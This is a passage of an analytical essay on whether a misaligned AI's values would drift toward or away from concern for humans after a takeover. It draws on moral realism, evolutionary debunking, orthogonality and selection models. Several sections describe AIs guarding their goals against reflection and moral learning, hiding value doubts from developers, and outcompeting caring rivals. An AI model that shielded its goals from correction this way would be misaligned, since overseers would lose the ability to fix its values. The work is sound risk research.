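Many people who worry about AI hold that humans would come to share the same values after enough reflection, while AIs would end up with different ones. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* challenges that combination of views. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to have messy minds with no separate goal component, so their final values would depend on exactly how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith points out that this describes people too. He grants that humans share bodies, genes and upbringing that AIs lack, but says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make humans converge. He calls human convergence on reflection "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

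MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar view by a different route. They consider three possibilities: almost no beings converge, humans converge only with one another, or a large share of humans, aliens and AIs all converge. They think their argument makes the second, which is commonly expected, less plausible. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences can't guide everyone to it. Something in the world itself would have to, such as one view having far stronger arguments than any other, and that would presumably influence AIs as well.

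Reflection offers hope after an AI takeover only if it pulls different values together, and if it doesn't, the future under human control looks worse. This matters much less for survival. Nearly all humans care about some other humans, so nearly all the futures they might choose on reflection would probably have people in them, even if no two of those futures were alike. An AI that had never cared about anyone would not be limited in this way. So the common expectation could be right about survival but wrong about the best possible future.

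### Moral change as evidence

The trend toward wider moral concern since the Enlightenment is some evidence about what happens when many people revise their values over a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys, which found that as societies industrialise and then move into knowledge work, they tend to shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values and from "survival" to "self-expression" values. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

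Values can move in the same direction and still grow further apart, though. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed the survey's data in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) and found that national values had diverged in recent decades, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. Rich Western countries moved faster than the rest.

The trend also has explanations that don't involve reflection. It could be a single wave of influence that happened to come from the West. If China had had the Industrial Revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be more authoritarian. Liberal values might also have spread because they help an industrial economy grow, in which case they might not last once the economy stops needing human workers. Or countries may have become more alike to make trade easier and war less likely.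 MacAskill and Moorhouse note that none of these would make moral progress continue after AI transforms the economy. These explanations also wouldn't apply to an AI that had taken over and had no trading partners and no need for workers.

People are also poor judges of whether the change was progress, because the process that produced modern values also produced the people who now approve of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a utilitarian who counts every additional happy life as a gain might see the fall in family size as a great loss. If the US fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, the country would have over a billion people. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. Other changes could count as similar losses under many moral views.

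Some moral progress probably came from thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who, within one lifetime, went from not caring about slavery outside their own group to thinking that it mattered, and others whose principles changed for good after a book or film. But these people could already feel sympathy, and a story that moved them would do nothing to a mind without it. Much of the remaining progress came from groups who protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. Humans living under an all-powerful AI could complain, but they couldn't back up their complaints with strikes or votes.

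### What an AI's reflection would work on

Reflection would change nothing important for some AIs. Clippy, a robot in *On the limits of idealized values*, has a slot in its code that holds the instruction to maximise paper clips, so learning more and thinking faster would only help it find better ways to make them. But humans, and probably present-day AIs, have a jumble of desires and habits, so they have to work out what they want.

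If an AI starts with a jumble of values, the result of reflection depends on what those values are. If the wire-bending AI has only a drive to bend metal, a dislike of idle machines and a taste for neat stacks of clips, no way of settling the conflicts between them would produce concern for people.

If an AI picked up humane dispositions in training, reflection has more to build on, but a lot depends on how the AI regards them. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about curiosity, that an AI may replace a useful impulse it isn't fond of, applies to kindness too. Suppose an AI became reluctant to hurt people because hurting them lost it reward. It could regard this reluctance in either of two ways and behave identically in training. If it sees the reluctance as a rule of thumb for staying out of trouble, it may discard the rule once it controls the world and can't get into trouble. If it values gentleness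 for its own sake, reflection will protect gentleness and might extend it to cases that training never covered.

People sometimes come to value for its own sake something they first valued only as a means. Someone may drive to the same supermarket a hundred times just to buy food, then move to another city and miss the drive. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* uses this example to show that people don't keep means and ends separate. An AI that also failed to separate them could grow attached to people it had first kept alive because they were useful, but it could equally grow attached to its furnaces.

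Chance also affects where reflection leads. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their whole outlook to a single thought they had one day when they were about six. If something had prevented the thought that day, it might not have come later, or might have mattered less. In an AI with both humane and alien dispositions, a similarly small accident could determine which prevail.

An AI might also refuse to reflect freely. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what someone buying their partner a birthday present would do if they suspected that years of ethical reflection would convince them to spend the money on strangers. Most people would buy the present. An AI that guards its goals would have a stronger reason to ignore where reflection might lead. If it wanted to make wire and expected open-ended reflection to leave it indifferent to wire, it would treat reflection as a threat. It might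 still allow inquiry within limits, as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. Such inquiry would leave its main goal intact but might change its lesser concerns.

### How a minor concern could disappear

An AI that cares nine times as much about wire as about people can be coherent, so consistency alone never requires it to stop caring about people. The danger comes when it turns a loose concern into an exact rule, because similar-looking rules can lead to very different decisions.

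Suppose the AI gives wire a weight of 0.9 and human welfare a weight of 0.1, and has one universe of resources to divide between them. If each unit of resources spent on a goal adds as much value as the last, a unit always adds 0.9 when spent on wire and 0.1 when spent on people, so the AI spends everything on wire. If the value of each goal instead grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so that every doubling counts equally, the best division gives people 10%, which would be an enormous number of worlds. The AI gives people the same weight in both cases. The rule for how value grows with resources is one of the free parameters that MacAskill and Moorhouse say reflection can't settle.

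A third rule would favour people even more, by making the desire for wire easy to satisfy and the concern for people hard to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that growing wealth makes humans generous in this way. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. An AI's desires needn't follow the same pattern as a billionaire's, but its wealth alone is a poor reason to expect its minor concerns to outweigh its main desires.

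A concern can also fade because acting on it takes effort or resources, even if no one decides to remove it. A commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives the example of honouring ancestors, which most Westerners have largely stopped doing. It doesn't conflict with their other values, but it takes effort, and the ancestors don't demand it. An AI that took control while it still cared a little about people might at first protect their land and repair their power stations. If it reconsidered this every century, it would find each time that the protection used some wire and that doing slightly less had not harmed the AI.

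## The case that moral facts would draw any capable mind

If moral realists are right, people could matter whether or not an AI cares about them, and a capable enough mind might discover this much as it discovers truths about prime numbers. An AI that gradually stopped caring about people could then be mistaken, even if it made no mistake by its own standards. The pull of moral facts, unlike that of human writing, wouldn't depend on what the AI had read, so even an AI that had only ever wanted wire could find out that torture is wrong.

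Getting from moral facts to a good outcome for people takes four steps:

1. There are moral facts that apply to every mind.
2. A capable AI would find them.
3. Finding them would move the AI to act on them.
4. What they require is good for humans.

Suppose each of the four steps has a 60% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13%. Nobody has a basis for the 60%, which only illustrates how the steps combine. At 80% each, the chance would be 41%. At 60%, there is also a 9% chance that the first three steps hold and the fourth fails, in which case the AI faithfully acts on moral truths that are bad for people. If any of the first three fails, moral facts don't guide the AI, though it might still treat people well for some other reason.

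### Which moral facts would be enough

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Of the 1,719 who answered the question on moral realism, 62% accepted or leaned toward it and 26% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. A smaller group of 1,024 also said which kind of theory they favoured, and some chose more than one:

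| Theory | What it claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Moral facts are part of the natural world, like facts about health | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | Moral facts are real but are not the kind that science studies | 27% |
| Constructivism | Moral facts depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgments | 21% |
| Expressivism | Moral statements express attitudes and don't describe facts | 11% |
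| Error theory | Moral statements try to describe facts, but there are none | 5% |

Not all of these theories support the argument when the AI is alien. If moral facts depend on the attitudes an agent already has, the moral facts for an AI that cares only about wire might be about wire. Some forms of naturalism have a similar problem. If "good" just means whatever makes humans flourish, an AI could learn everything about it and remain indifferent, as an entomologist can know what is good for locusts and use that knowledge to wipe them out. The argument works only if moral facts give every agent a reason to act, and probably fewer than 62% of philosophers believe in such facts.

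### Evolution and moral knowledge

Sharon Street's "Darwinian Dilemma" (2006) gives the best-known reason to doubt that anyone could find moral facts. Natural selection shaped what people value, because ancestors who loved their children, returned favours and got angry at cheats left more descendants. A moral realist can say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, but then human values could match the truth only by luck. The realist can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who saw the truth. Street thinks that is bad science, because parents who look after their children have more surviving children whether or not looking after them is right.

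In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate evolutionary debunking arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they once took a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. If natural selection gave people their values in the way the pill gave this person the belief, people also lack a good reason to hold those values.

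As Dale and Saad summarise them, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) think evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Selection is unlikely to have produced impartial concern, since people who treated strangers' interests as equal to their own would have lost out to people who didn't. De Lazari-Radek and Singer credit the ability to reason, which helped our ancestors survive but also lets people do things that were no use to those ancestors, such as higher mathematics. They think moral insight could be another such by-product. Michael Huemer, another realist, has argued that the spread of liberal values across many societies is evidence that people are slowly finding moral truths, although economic growth and Western influence could also explain that spread.

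Street replies that reason alone can't correct for natural selection's influence on moral judgments, because people test each judgment against others that selection also shaped and made unreliable. Some critics answer that this debunking argument would also discredit human vision and arithmetic, since selection shaped those too. That reply is weaker than it looks, because seeing predators where there were none would have made an eye less useful, and nobody has shown that false moral beliefs were less useful than true ones.

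Street's argument challenges the first two steps together. Either moral facts of the kind that would draw in an alien AI do not exist, as she concludes, or they exist but nobody can expect to find them.

### The pill an AI has taken

A language model can have the same problem even though it has no ancestors who survived by loving their children, because it learns its moral ideas from people whose values natural selection shaped. It can pick up the idea that family comes first without having a family. Dale and Saad warn that an AI may inherit its makers' errors about value this way, even when the makers try to give it the correct values.

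Training gives an AI a second reason to doubt its moral beliefs. Companies reward a model for being useful and agreeable, and those rewards have no more connection to moral truth than reproductive success does. A capable AI would know that its values were shaped this way. Dale and Saad expect that some AIs might come to distrust the values people gave them, like a child from a strict religious home who keeps her doubts to herself until she reaches a place where she can think freely.

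That distrust could be a first step toward moral truth. If the AI threw out everything that selection or training explained, it might be left with only what reason supports, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer would expect to be concern for everyone. But it might be left with nothing, or throw out the wrong things. Dale and Saad give the example of an AI that learns to reject prejudice in favour of one's own species because it grew out of tribal instincts. The AI might then reject everything else that grew out of those instincts, including the importance of friends and family.

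An unsound argument can change an AI's values as easily as a sound one, so philosophical argument could also be a source of undirected drift. An AI with some freedom in how it responds could even seek out the arguments most likely to move its values in the direction it prefers. Dale and Saad propose a test of how AIs respond to such arguments. Researchers would give a panel of AIs, each with a different moral outlook, fabricated evidence that the human belief that premature death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected with any moral fact. The panel would then vote on whether to kill a person, whom they wrongly believe to be real, in exchange for a slightly larger budget.

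Dale and Saad would rather have AIs that revise their values too little than too much, because one bad revision could make a safe AI catastrophic. A ruling AI that took the same precaution would be just as slow to accept correct moral arguments as mistaken ones.

Realists can still hope that an AI would reason well enough to work out moral truths from scratch. The comparison with mathematics encourages that hope, but a training process can check whether a proof is valid and reward the AI accordingly, while nobody has an agreed way to check a moral conclusion. An AI could therefore become superhuman at mathematics without any training signal that improved its moral judgment.

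### Beliefs and motives

If the AI does find out that flattening a city for its metal is wrong, whether it then stops depends partly on which side is right in a dispute about moral motivation. Internalists hold that anyone who believes an act is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to doing it. Externalists hold that someone could sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at all averse to doing it. Of the 1,429 philosophers who answered PhilPapers' question on this, 41% favoured internalism, 39% externalism, and 25% gave some other answer.

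Discovering moral facts would move a mind that had never cared about right and wrong only if realism and internalism were both true. If philosophers' opinions on the two were independent, about 25% would accept both. The real figure is probably lower, because internalism is one of the main reasons people give for expressivism, a form of anti-realism.

Psychopaths are the standard problem case for internalists, since some psychopaths can say accurately which acts are wrong but don't seem to care. Internalists usually reply that such a person doesn't really believe that cruelty is wrong and only knows that other people call it wrong. They could say the same of an AI that had learned to use the word "wrong" perfectly by predicting human text. This reply protects internalism but makes moral belief much harder to acquire, so an AI that knew everything ever written about ethics might still not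 have grasped the moral facts in the way that would motivate it.

An AI that already wanted to do what is best, whatever that turned out to be, would act on moral discoveries even if externalism is true. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse contrast this desire with that of someone who wants to help the poor, believes that this is best, and would carry on even if she learned that it wasn't. They think few people have the first kind of desire, and say that most have a number of things they like and want more of. A misaligned AI probably lacks that desire too, although training might leave it with a weak desire to do the right thing.

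### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom gave the main argument against expecting moral discovery to change an AI's goals. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be, so a brilliant mind could want nearly anything and so could a dull one. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

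What *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) calls the motivating belief objection to the orthogonality thesis combines internalism with realism. If some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, a superintelligence would have to have certain goals and could not have others.

Bostrom argues that his thesis could be true even if moral beliefs can motivate action. A very intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation its moral beliefs gave it. It might never acquire those beliefs, because intelligence doesn't guarantee them. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. The thesis could hold even if any fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and act on them, since an agent could be superb at planning and lack some other faculty that full rationality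 requires. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, which may be irrational but wouldn't stop him from planning brilliantly.

These replies show that an intelligent agent with terrible goals is possible even if moral truths are motivating, but they don't show how common such agents would be. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph, contrary to what he claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that clever agents with bad goals are possible from the stronger claim needed to argue for AI risk, and argues that writers on AI risk defend the first but rely on the second. Bostrom's paper does say that its thesis concerns logical possibility. To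 make a prediction about drift, the pessimist must also argue that moral truth would fail to motivate the AIs that people or other AIs are likely to build.

Bostrom's thesis fits David Hume's view that a belief can never move anyone to act without some desire. Immanuel Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it. In a 2010 paper, Chalmers set out what each view would mean for a superintelligent machine. If Hume was right, the machine's values are independent of its intelligence, so its makers have to get the values right themselves. If Kant was right, the makers have less control over its values, but those values will improve as it becomes more rational.

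### The Go player and the general

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they imagine something like a human mind but far more capable, and humans can reflect on their goals and change them. When people say that any intelligence can go with any goal, they mean skill at achieving a goal that someone else has set. An AI with only the second kind might play Go brilliantly but never consider anything outside the game. It becomes dangerous once it can think about the wider world and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off.

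Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An AI that could outmanoeuvre humanity would need to think like the general, and they question why such a mind would not also consider whether its goals were worth pursuing. They list thoughts that a superintelligent Go player could have under the usual argument, such as that it should kill all humans to improve its chances of winning, and thoughts that it supposedly couldn't have, such as that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find the distinction arbitrary.

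Müller and Cannon's challenge works against anyone who thinks that a superintelligence couldn't even consider moral questions. But a mind can have a thought without acting on it. One of the supposedly unavailable thoughts is that stabbing the human hurts them and should therefore be avoided. The Go player could easily know that stabbing hurts the human, and that humans conclude from this that it should be avoided. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether the Go player would draw that conclusion itself. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who relies on the possibility of an AI having moral insight without moral motivation needs to argue for it. That is fair, but the claim that insight would bring motivation also needs an argument.

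They also point out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can do so, but not that moral facts cause the revisions. People may be weighing one existing concern against another, and an AI that reflected in that way would be limited to the concerns it already had.

A misaligned AI that has taken over is some evidence against the claim that moral facts would draw any capable mind. It was able to outwit human institutions, but moral facts had not yet led it to leave them alone. If moral facts do draw capable minds, they must do so only at a higher level of ability or after a long time. A realist could answer that the AI had never had a safe opportunity to think about ethics, or that taking control was right.

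### Avoiding moral knowledge

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect motivation to be a problem even if moral facts lead people to the same beliefs. If externalism is true, people may come to believe the moral truth and not act on it, just as many people think they ought to give more to charity but don't. If internalism is true, people may choose not to learn things that would make them act against their own interests. They suggest this may be why people dislike lectures about charity.

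An AI that guards its goals would have the same reason to avoid moral knowledge as to avoid open-ended reflection, since either might change those goals. It could recognize that risk without knowing what the moral truths are. If its goal were to make wire, it could put off moral philosophy indefinitely, because making wire doesn't require any.

An AI might find it hard to avoid moral arguments, though. Dale and Saad think developers would fail if they tried to keep an AI from learning the premises of debunking arguments. The premises are scattered across huge datasets in many forms, and deleting the patterns of reasoning behind them could damage the AI's thinking on other subjects. The AI might also notice that someone had withheld information and conclude that the information would have changed its values. An AI that tried to keep its successors away from moral arguments would meet the same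 obstacles. These obstacles make moral learning more likely, but they don't make a reluctant AI more likely to act on what it learns.

### What morality might ask

Even an AI that found the moral truth and devoted itself to it might not be good for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would strike most people as "very weird and even alien". Morality would stay fairly close to what people want if it came from human preferences, but it need not if it is independent of them.

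Some writers recommend planning as though Hume was right, because they assume that superintelligences that converge on correct values will be friendly to humans. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) calls this optimism "illicitly anthropocentric". It suggests that superintelligences might come to believe in a God to whom humans are irrelevant, and that even those designed to be friendly might realise that people don't matter and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose.

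An AI drawn to moral facts could still replace humanity if, as one familiar theory holds, the right thing to do is to create as much welfare as possible, whoever has it. Suppose that keeping one person fed, housed and warm takes 2,000 watts, and that a computer could run a mind with equally good experiences on 20 watts. The power that supports ten billion people would then support a trillion of these minds, with a hundred times as much welfare. Leaving people alone on Earth might use very little energy compared with what is available elsewhere, but under a theory that always requires the most welfare, even a small loss is wrong. An AI that acted on this theory would replace humanity because it was moral, and its kindness would not protect people.

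The example depends on assumptions that many philosophers reject. One is that computers can have experiences. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Another is consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts only by their results. Only 31% favoured it, and some consequentialists would give extra weight to people who already exist. Under most other moral theories, it would be wrong to kill ten billion people even to create a trillion happier minds. If one of those theories is true, an AI that followed it would let humans survive.

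An AI that cared about moral truth might still not let people live as they like. In the same survey, 26% leaned toward the view that eating meat is wrong in ordinary circumstances, and 18% toward the view that eating any animal product is. If either group is right, humans commit an enormous wrong against farm animals every year, and such an AI would have a reason to stop them. People could live decent lives under its rule, but they would not control some things that many of them value.

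If there are moral truths, a future could also be compatible with the values people would hold after informed thought but not with human survival. Suppose the best future contains only more efficient minds, and the moral facts would lead people to agree if they thought about it long enough. That future would be mostly great by their considered standards, but it would have no people in it. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for human extinction being the best outcome, and they note that it might come about without harming anyone, for example if people simply had no more children. They don't recommend this view, but they describe a person who accepts it and is sad, as a human, to have reached it.

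## The case that competition decides which values last

Human writing, reflection and moral facts would each change what an AI wants, but competition can change which goals the most powerful AIs have even if no AI changes what it wants. Suppose two AIs took over and split the world between them. One wants to make wire but uses a few resources to keep people alive, and the other wants only to grow. If the second keeps expanding slightly faster, it will end up with nearly everything.

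### When selection acts on goals

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, borrows three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. The conditions don't require genes, and web browsers meet them. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers, and its replacement, Microsoft Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

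Selection can act on AIs' goals only if the goals differ between AIs, pass from one AI to the next, and affect how fast the AIs that hold them spread. If the AIs that like wire are spreading because they run on better chips, selection is favouring the chips, and the liking for wire spreads only because those AIs happen to have it.

Inheritance is the least certain of these conditions. Hendrycks notes that even an AI trained from scratch resembles earlier ones, because developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. That reuse would reliably pass on abilities but might not pass on goals, since the casting machine had the same reward as its predecessor but a different goal. If each successor's goals were unrelated to its predecessor's, a fast-growing lineage would have no particular goals to spread.

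An AI that rules alone and polices its copies removes competition. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) calls a world with a single decision-making power at the top a singleton. He argues that if evolution would otherwise destroy what people value, a singleton is the only way to prevent it. But a takeover doesn't guarantee a singleton. Several AIs might take over together, or one AI might send copies to distant stars. An order to a colony 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and by then the colony may have built many generations of successors.

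### Selection and inheritance in one equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates selection from every other cause of change in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) / w̄ + E(wᵢ × Δzᵢ) / w̄

Here zᵢ is some trait of AI number *i*, such as the share of its resources that it spends on people, wᵢ is the number of successors it leaves, and Δzᵢ is the difference between its successors' trait and its own. The averages of zᵢ and wᵢ over all the AIs are z̄ and w̄. Cov is the covariance, which is negative if the AIs that spend more on people leave fewer successors, and E is the average over all the AIs.

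The first term is selection. The second covers changes between an AI and its successors, and the other views of drift disagree about these changes. On the random-walk view they average out to zero, and on the view that human writing pulls values back, they move values toward human ones.

Suppose half of the AIs spend 10% of their resources on people and the rest spend nothing, so average spending is 5%. In each round, an AI that spends nothing leaves two successors, and one that spends 10% leaves 1.8 on average. If successors spend the same share as their predecessors, average spending falls by 0.26 percentage points, which is the covariance between spending and number of successors (−0.005) divided by the average number of successors (1.9). But if the successors of the indifferent AIs pick up a little concern for people from human writing and spend 0.5% on them, this adds 0.26 points, and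 the average stays at 5%.

Concern for people can persist despite competition if some successors of uncaring AIs turn out to care. Suppose every AI either cares about people or doesn't, caring AIs leave 1% fewer successors, and 0.5% of uncaring AIs' successors turn out to care. If caring AIs always pass on their concern, the share of AIs that care settles at 0.5% ÷ 1%, or half. If caring AIs instead leave 10% fewer successors, the share settles at 5%, and if they leave less than 0.5% fewer, every AI ends up caring.

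But competition can also select against the pull of human writing toward caring values. A rival lineage that trained its successors without human writing, and so never produced a caring one, would outgrow the lineage that is half caring by about 0.5% a round.

### When chance outweighs selection

In a small enough group, luck matters more than selection. The usual rule in population genetics is that selection prevails when the number of competitors, *N*, multiplied by the advantage or disadvantage, *s*, is well above 1. When the product is well below 1, chance prevails. Suppose a population stays at *N* AIs, and one of them starts to care about people at a cost of *s* to its growth. The chance that its descendants eventually replace all the others is approximately

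(e²ˢ − 1) / (e²ᴺˢ − 1)

| Competing AIs (*N*) | Chance if caring costs nothing | Chance if caring costs 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 in 100 billion |

*N* is the number of independent lineages, so a million copies that rise and fall together count as one. If five AIs divided the world after a takeover, a 1% disadvantage would hardly matter compared with luck, and the outcome would look much like a random walk. Even a disadvantage of one billionth would begin to matter if a billion AIs competed.

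### A small cost over many rounds

Small losses matter in large populations because they compound. Suppose two lineages start out equal, and the first gives up 1% of its resources every round to keep humans alive while the second reinvests everything. After 500 rounds, the first is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the size of the second. If it gave up one billionth each round instead, it would be only 0.00005% smaller than the second.

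The lineage in this example gives up more resources as it grows, but giving up a fixed amount does much less damage. If keeping humans alive uses 10% of the lineage's starting resources in every round, and whatever remains doubles, the lineage ends up about 20% smaller than its rival however many rounds follow. Competition therefore disadvantages an AI that wants people to flourish across the universe much more than one that just leaves the Earth alone.

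Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It can lose its resources and die out, or it can survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the world keeps shrinking. In the second case, even a lineage with 0.7% of its rival's size could be enormous. The blog post *On Evolved Values* says that if you are content with your present values, tendencies like yours "will become a declining fraction of future behavior". People protected by a lineage with a shrinking share could still live decent lives as long as the faster-growing lineages didn't take its territory, but Bostrom doubts that those lineages could be kept out forever.

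### What competition might remove

Bostrom's paper argues against assuming that evolution will keep producing things worth having because it has produced minds, language and science so far, but it doesn't predict a bad outcome. In one of his scenarios, people copy their minds onto computers and then hire specialist software for arithmetic, for language and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose ground to everyone else. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious, but the work that pays is endless drudgery.

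Bostrom argues that average incomes are high today because the economy has long grown faster than the population. Humans reproduce slowly, and few of them try to have as many descendants as possible, although sperm banks would make that easy for men. Copied minds could multiply almost instantly. If nothing limited the copying, their population might double in days, faster than any economy could grow, until the average mind earned barely enough to keep running. A lineage in that position would have no resources to spare for anything beyond its own survival, which might rule out supporting humans.

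Extravagance sometimes survives competition because it shows strength. Peacocks grow huge tails that only fit birds can sustain, and an AI might keep a thriving human civilisation for the same reason. Bostrom doubts that display would preserve what people value, though. An auditor could verify an AI's wealth using fewer resources, and displays can be pure waste, like the Kwakiutl ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed vast amounts of property.

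Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has and a few more, so it will tend to do better even if it rarely breaks the law. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts AIs as selfish when they help people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because humans lose some control.

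Most of this argument concerns the years before a takeover, when companies and armies choose which AIs to copy. Hendrycks expects people to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he isn't reassured that humans make the choice. He thinks the open question is how strong this selection will be, which depends on how quickly AIs adapt, how varied they are and how fiercely their makers compete.

After a takeover by several AIs, competition among them would favour whichever goals produced the fastest growth. That would work against an obsession with paper clips as well as against kindness, and there is no obvious reason for the favoured goals to include concern for people.

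In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates two worries about competition. One is that it can leave every competitor worse off, as when two countries build arsenals that neither wants. They then have a reason to make a deal, and better technology may help them keep it. The other worry is that some values are at a disadvantage whatever deals are available. His main example is "locusts", agents that want to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. An AI that wanted paper clips wouldn't burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, because it would rather turn the galaxy into paper clips. A locust would burn it, and since it wants to burn galaxies, no deal could persuade it to slow down.

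Locusts could arise without anyone building them deliberately. Carlsmith suggests that an agent may gain an edge by coming to value growth or power for its own sake, in which case competition would gradually push values in that direction. He is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be, because they would need intelligence to build spaceships and outwit each other, and any mind that can model itself and the world might be conscious. If they were conscious, that would matter for the value of the future, but it would not protect humans.

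### Goals that recommend the same behaviour

Most long-range goals should lead to the same early behaviour. An AI that wants happy people and an AI that wants wire should both gather resources as fast as they can, defend them, and decide what to build when there is nothing left to gather. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and differ only in how they finally use their gains. If it is true, the two goals lead to the same growth, and selection favours neither.

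Christiano made a related argument in 2013, which *Should we expect the future to be good* divides into three premises. The first is roughly that if each generation deliberately creates the next, the people who care most about the future will have the most influence on it. Competition would then favor patient agents, whatever their goals. An AI that used 10% of its resources on present pleasures each round would have about 1/38,000 of a patient rival's resources after 100 rounds. *Should we expect the future to be good* still finds no principled way to put a precise probability on a good future, because so many unknown factors will interact to shape it.

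Storing a long-term goal takes very few resources. A space probe that carried factory designs and maps of the sky could also carry instructions about what to build in the end. If the extra data slowed it by one part in a billion, then after five billion light years of travel it would be five light years behind a rival without the data, roughly the distance between neighbouring stars. In an endless universe, the gap would keep widening until the faster probes had surrounded the slower ones. In our universe, distant galaxies are receding too quickly for anyone to reach them, so the race has to end before that happens.

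Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. Good agents might refuse to lie or steal, have frail humans to protect, or stop to think while a less reflective rival acts. He concedes that he can always make the assumption fail by inventing a rival whose values suit the contest, and that such a rival might not exist. Competitiveness also may not be a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

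Even if the assumption holds, it does little for people alive at the time of a takeover. An AI that copied a locust's strategy until it had settled the last galaxy would treat the Earth as a locust would. If it planned to make people happy billions of years later, it might dismantle the Earth first and re-create people afterward.

If no goal gives an AI a competitive advantage, the mixture of goals at the end of the expansion will be roughly the mixture at the start. A humane AI would be protected from being outgrown, but so would a wire-loving AI. If none of the AIs that took over cared about people, this kind of competition would give their successors no reason to start.

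### The price of guarding against drift

Carlsmith also lists the possibility that some agents won't mind if their values drift, and so won't use resources to prevent it. Salib's cautious AI would put off building a stronger successor until it could pass on its goals, while a rival that only wanted its successors to be powerful could go ahead at once. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources and double them each generation, but the careful one takes 10% longer per generation. When the careless lineage has finished 110 generations, the careful one has finished 100 and has about a thousandth of its rival's resources.

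Competition could stop AIs from freezing their values, even though each of them would like to. It also favors some stability, because a goal can't become common if its holders keep failing to pass it on. The AIs that do best might keep a few broad aims, such as keeping their lineage powerful, and let the rest drift. Concern for people would be protected from drift only if it were one of those aims.

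### How long the competition lasts

The 500 rounds in the earlier example may be more than the universe allows. A lineage that doubled every round would be about 10¹⁵⁰ times its original size after 500 rounds, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Humans use about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. Our galaxy has on the order of 100 billion stars, and a few billion galaxies are probably within reach. Growing from our present energy use to the output of all those stars would take only about 110 doublings. After that many doublings, a lineage that gave up 1% of its resources at each one would still be a third of its rival's size.

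Rivals can also replace each other without any growth. On a fixed stock of computers, a new AI could replace an old one every hour, and Hendrycks expects that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. The limit of 110 doublings helps the caring lineage only if it can keep the resources it has.

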